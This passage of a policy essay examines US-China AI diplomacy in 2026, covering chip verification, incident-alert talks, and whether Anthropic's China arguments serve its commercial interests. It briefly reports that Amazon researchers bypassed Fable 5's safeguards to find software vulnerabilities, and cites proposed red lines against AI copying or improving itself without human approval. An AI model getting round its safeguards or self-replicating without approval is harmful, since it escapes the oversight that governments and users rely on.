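| Checks built into chips | A chip's location, and perhaps its work | Use of chips with the checks | The owner may tamper with them or distrust them |
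| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Protection for people who speak | Hard to guarantee in an authoritarian state |

Checking a chip's location could be fairly simple. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The Chip Security bill, one of the three that Amodei supports, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips.

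Checking what a chip has been doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. If a developer hid a large run, its chips would hold fingerprints that matched no declared run. In a RAND report on verifying AI agreements, Baker and colleagues (2025) think states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the tools.

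In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding welcomes Anthropic's wish for safety talks with China, but says tighter chip controls "will undermine cooperation", especially if checks built into chips prove useful. His reason is probably that the checks work only in chips that have them. Controls push Chinese labs towards Huawei, and the United States cannot add a monitoring feature to Huawei's chips unless China agrees. Beijing may also be suspicious of American chips with such features, since it summoned Nvidia in 2025 over an alleged hidden capability. Ding accepts that the controls might be worth the harm to cooperation, and asks Anthropic to acknowledge that harm.

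The objection is weaker for other forms of verification. Baker and colleagues also describe monitoring devices that sit outside the chip, which the two countries could design together and attach to Huawei's hardware as well as Nvidia's. Inspectors can visit a data centre whatever chips it contains. But both methods require China's consent, and Ding worries more broadly that tighter controls make consent harder to get.

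### Whether to seek a lead or an agreement first

Anthropic wants the United States to secure its lead before talks with China. In its favourable scenario for 2028, a large and growing lead gives the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. A country that expects to fall further behind has a reason to settle early, but it may also think that the stronger side will have no need to keep its promises later.

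That fear came up in Beijing before Trump's visit in May 2026. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), Mark Beall, who favours such a deal, recalls telling a Chinese counterpart how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build nuclear cooperation after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would do little to reassure someone who thinks this way.

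Tegmark's plan, in which each country first bans uncontrollable AI at home, does not require the US to be ahead of China in AI. It avoids provoking a race, but it leaves Washington with little to offer or threaten if Beijing does not see China's interests as Tegmark does.

Some scientists have tried to prepare an agreement without waiting for either government. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for emergency agreements between states and for research on verification. The chip controls were in force during these meetings, so they have not prevented scientists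 from talking. They could still hinder talks between governments, which have more to lose from an agreement.

### The talks of late 2026

Beijing dismissed Amodei's September essay as a Cold War script, but within weeks it agreed to discuss AI risks with Washington. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

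Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, though the White House called the subject "super intelligence". The next round was due in November.

They left most of the details for later. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, had raised similar questions for the November round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two sides needed to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then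 decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. They also had to decide what should happen to a country that fails to report one. The account also wanted other countries to have a voice.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule on remote access took effect. Bessent had said beforehand that the two countries would use a dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear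 weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). The new agreement would widen that to cover major military operations.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no military pledge. Neither account mentions a working alert channel or a session of the dialogue. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November, so it is unclear whether officials held it.

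In the article under that caption, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China already requires a security assessment before any public release, and that more than 700 models had completed one by the end of 2025. But Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

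These events fit neither side's predictions well. The talks began when the American lead was, by Anthropic's own estimate, only "at least several months", so China was willing to discuss safety without being far behind. It also kept talking when the United States tightened the controls. But an incident channel commits each country to little, and the two governments made progress by setting the chip dispute aside. They have not tried to agree on limits to AI development, where the controls would matter most.

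Xinhua reported that Xi called for keeping AI under human control. This is some evidence that China's leaders take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but they could still refuse to let foreigners inspect the country's data centres.

Amodei's terms for a joint slowdown are verified compliance and continued export controls, which leave an agreement possible but hard to reach. He has not offered to relax the controls in return for China slowing its AI development, and Bessent described American chip policy after Shenzhen as a "very firm line". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.

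## Whose interests the labs' race argument serves

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs for customers, and the measures it asks for would weaken those labs. The company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its critics therefore ask whether its warnings about China also serve its business interests.

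### The critics' case

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark left it to "a separate analysis" whether the call to build quickly came from a wish to avoid regulation. He added only that most other industries, "from big tobacco to big oil", had found creative arguments against regulation to defend their profits. The comparison with tobacco companies is imperfect because they played down the harm their products did, whereas Amodei writes long essays about the harm his could do.

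Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said such warnings might benefit an AI company commercially. If people believe AI will decide national security, he argued, the company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes both Liu and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who said that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Both were speaking to a Chinese state newspaper, and China has its own interest in ending the controls.

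Some American critics say much the same. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls Amodei's plan for slowing AI "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Going public is weak evidence that those ambitions come first, since a company that wanted to spend more on safety would also need money.

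Two weeks after Anthropic published its 2028 paper, Jeffrey Ding wrote in ChinAI that the paper had produced little useful debate. He was concerned that many of the people best placed to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to, and he noted that those already there include several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy. Experts' silence is therefore poor evidence that the paper is right, though these ties don't show that it is wrong.

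The Internet Governance Project (2026), an internet policy research group, objects that the leading labs urge the whole world to slow down together because AI may escape human control, while also urging the United States to speed up and keep China out because the two countries are racing. The group calls it incoherent to seek global pacing while denying chips to China and accusing it of theft. Amodei answers that the US lead makes a slowdown safe, so the two positions can be consistent. Holding both is also convenient for a lab, which can use the safety argument to support rules for its American rivals and the race argument to support barriers against Chinese ones.

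### Chips

Chip controls deprive Chinese labs of the input they most lack. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Chhabra, who is Anthropic's head of national security, also spoke of ensuring that American developers of frontier models, which include Anthropic, "remain dominant". Anthropic may also gain because American buyers can get the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China.

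However, the controls help OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's closest competitors, just as much. A company that cared only about profit could leave the lobbying to them and stay on good terms with Nvidia, which is Anthropic's strategic partner and chip supplier. China was once one of Nvidia's largest markets, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Money therefore explains Nvidia's opposition to the controls at least as easily as it explains Anthropic's support for them.

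William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that China is both the American technology industry's best customer and its biggest threat. He adds that companies need the revenue from sales there to develop their next products. Chipmakers bear most of the cost of losing those sales, while a lab that has already stopped serving Chinese firms bears little.

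### Chinese models and distillation

In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it without paying Moonshot. Some US officials considered banning American companies from using such models. In response, Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an open letter, posted by Microsoft (2026), which argued that open weights create competition and lower costs. Google and OpenAI signed it, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American lab that had not.

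Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that labs selling access to closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from rules that keep smaller competitors out. The letter's backers also had their own interests. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips whichever model runs on them.

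In a post that Anthropic published that month, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A ban, he wrote, "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal." He thought the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army, and that stopping American businesses from using public models would do nothing about that.

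This is good evidence against the simplest commercial explanation. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to get rid of cheap competitors, it could have supported a ban that officials were already considering. But the measures Amodei preferred would also reduce competition. With fewer chips, Chinese labs would release weaker models. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, which might be harder for open models to pass because their developers cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release.

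Distillation threatens a lab's prices more directly, because a company that copies Claude's abilities cheaply can charge less for them. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) therefore calls distillation "a commercial concern" and rejects Amodei's claim that it threatens security. Ding doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books.

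The settlement makes Anthropic look inconsistent, but it is irrelevant to whether distillation undermines the chip controls. If distillation does undermine them, anyone who thinks the controls make the world safer has a reason to restrict it too.

The scope of a new law would reveal more about its purpose. Supporters of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could restrict even models whose developers had copied nobody. A law against Chinese labs' use of fraudulent accounts would address the concern Amodei describes, but if it also stopped American start-ups from training models on Claude's answers, it would mainly protect Anthropic's sales.

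### Regulation and government contracts

Talk of a race can also help companies resist regulation at home. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* translates a *Beijing Cultural Review* editorial that accuses Silicon Valley investors such as Peter Thiel of playing up competition with China to win deregulation at home, while also seeking export controls abroad.

The second half of that charge does not fit Anthropic well. In 2026 the company endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Anthropic has also proposed a federal regulator, modelled on the aviation regulator, to screen advanced models before release.

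Karpf thinks Anthropic supports only regulation that gives it an advantage, because the company wants the government to require tests and audits that it already carries out. But any company that follows its own advice is open to this criticism. A better test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would force it to change. The race argument does limit which of those rules it will support. Because Amodei would slow down only as much as the American lead allows, he can accept audits and speed limits and still reject the pause that Lifland wants.

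The race argument might also help win government customers. Chhabra asked the Senate to ensure that the military and intelligence agencies used the best systems from all the leading American labs. Anthropic relies heavily on federal contracts, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Yet the company was willing to risk any goodwill its position on China had earned. The Pentagon blacklisted it in February 2026, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

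### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic had already turned away Chinese customers. It did not offer its models in China, but Chinese companies were using them through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would refuse any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue.

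That is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic could afford it, as investors valued the company at $183 billion that month. Its stated reasons were partly commercial. It said that Chinese law could force such customers to help the country's intelligence services, and that they might distil its models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Three months later, Chhabra cited the ban in the Senate as evidence that Anthropic put national security first.

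The training delay of November 2026 is harder to explain by commercial interest. It was to last at least six weeks, and Anthropic's American rivals had not promised to wait. In his essay that month, Amodei said the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But six weeks is short, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. Amodei himself says many recruits joined because of Anthropic's responsible practices.

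### The controls on Anthropic's own models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic itself. On 9 June the company had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. Two days later, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Amodei published an essay on AI policy in which he said the government should have the power to block models that outside assessment showed to be unacceptably dangerous.

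On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the order was the first time the government had treated a leading AI model, rather than the chips that run it, as a controlled item.

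Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, wrote that Amazon's report reportedly made the White House worry about China gaining access. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not deny China the ability that prompted it.

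The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models, staff for joint research and a large amount of computing power.

Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, writes that Anthropic "directly asked for this to happen". That goes too far, because Amodei had asked for a power based on outside assessment, and the government's order to suspend access gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the process was not "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But once a company tells officials that its technology is a matter of national security, it cannot choose how they act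 on that belief. *Fable's Iron Curtain* judges Anthropic's leaders sincere and attributes the order partly to a personality clash between Amodei and members of the administration.

The episode also complicates Liu's theory. Being "strategic infrastructure" may raise a company's value, but as Bove notes, the risk of the government switching off its models could hurt a share sale. The ban may also have helped Anthropic's competitors. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that it was "a great move for China", whose labs were releasing strong open models at about the same time.

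### Mixed motives and sound arguments

Anthropic's motives are almost certainly mixed, since it gave both security and competition as reasons for its service ban. Amodei also believes a leading company has more influence over how safely the rest of the industry behaves. On that view, commercial success helps safety, so a policy's benefit to Anthropic cannot show which aim came first.

The labs' interests don't determine whether the argument is sound. Chip controls slow China or fail to slow it regardless of who recommends them, and Mowshowitz supports Amodei's China bills while severely criticising his company. Motive matters more for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as Anthropic's estimate of the lead that tighter controls could produce and its suggestion that American labs would use that lead to work on safety.

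Evidence about a lab's motive is useful only if one motive makes that evidence more likely than the other does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of labs driven by safety would ask for chip controls, and so would 75% of labs driven by profit. Someone who first thought the two motives equally likely should put the chance of a safety motive at about 55% after hearing a lab ask. If 40% of safety-driven labs would voluntarily delay a new model, but only 10% of profit-driven labs would, a delay would raise that chance from 50% to 80%.

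Some future choices could be similarly informative:

- If the American lead grows to a year or more, a lab driven by safety should slow down by a comparable amount. One driven by profit would use the time to release better models.
- A safety-driven lab should keep supporting a strict law when it threatens one of the lab's own releases, or when rivals with weaker standards are gaining customers.
- It should also accept a distillation law that leaves American start-ups and independently developed open models alone, even if they undercut its prices.

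A lab's response to a Chinese offer to accept a verified slowdown in exchange for chips would be harder to interpret. A lab worried only about losing control of AI should take the offer seriously, while one protecting its market would want to refuse. But Amodei also fears Chinese military dominance, so he could refuse for that reason rather than to protect Anthropic's sales.
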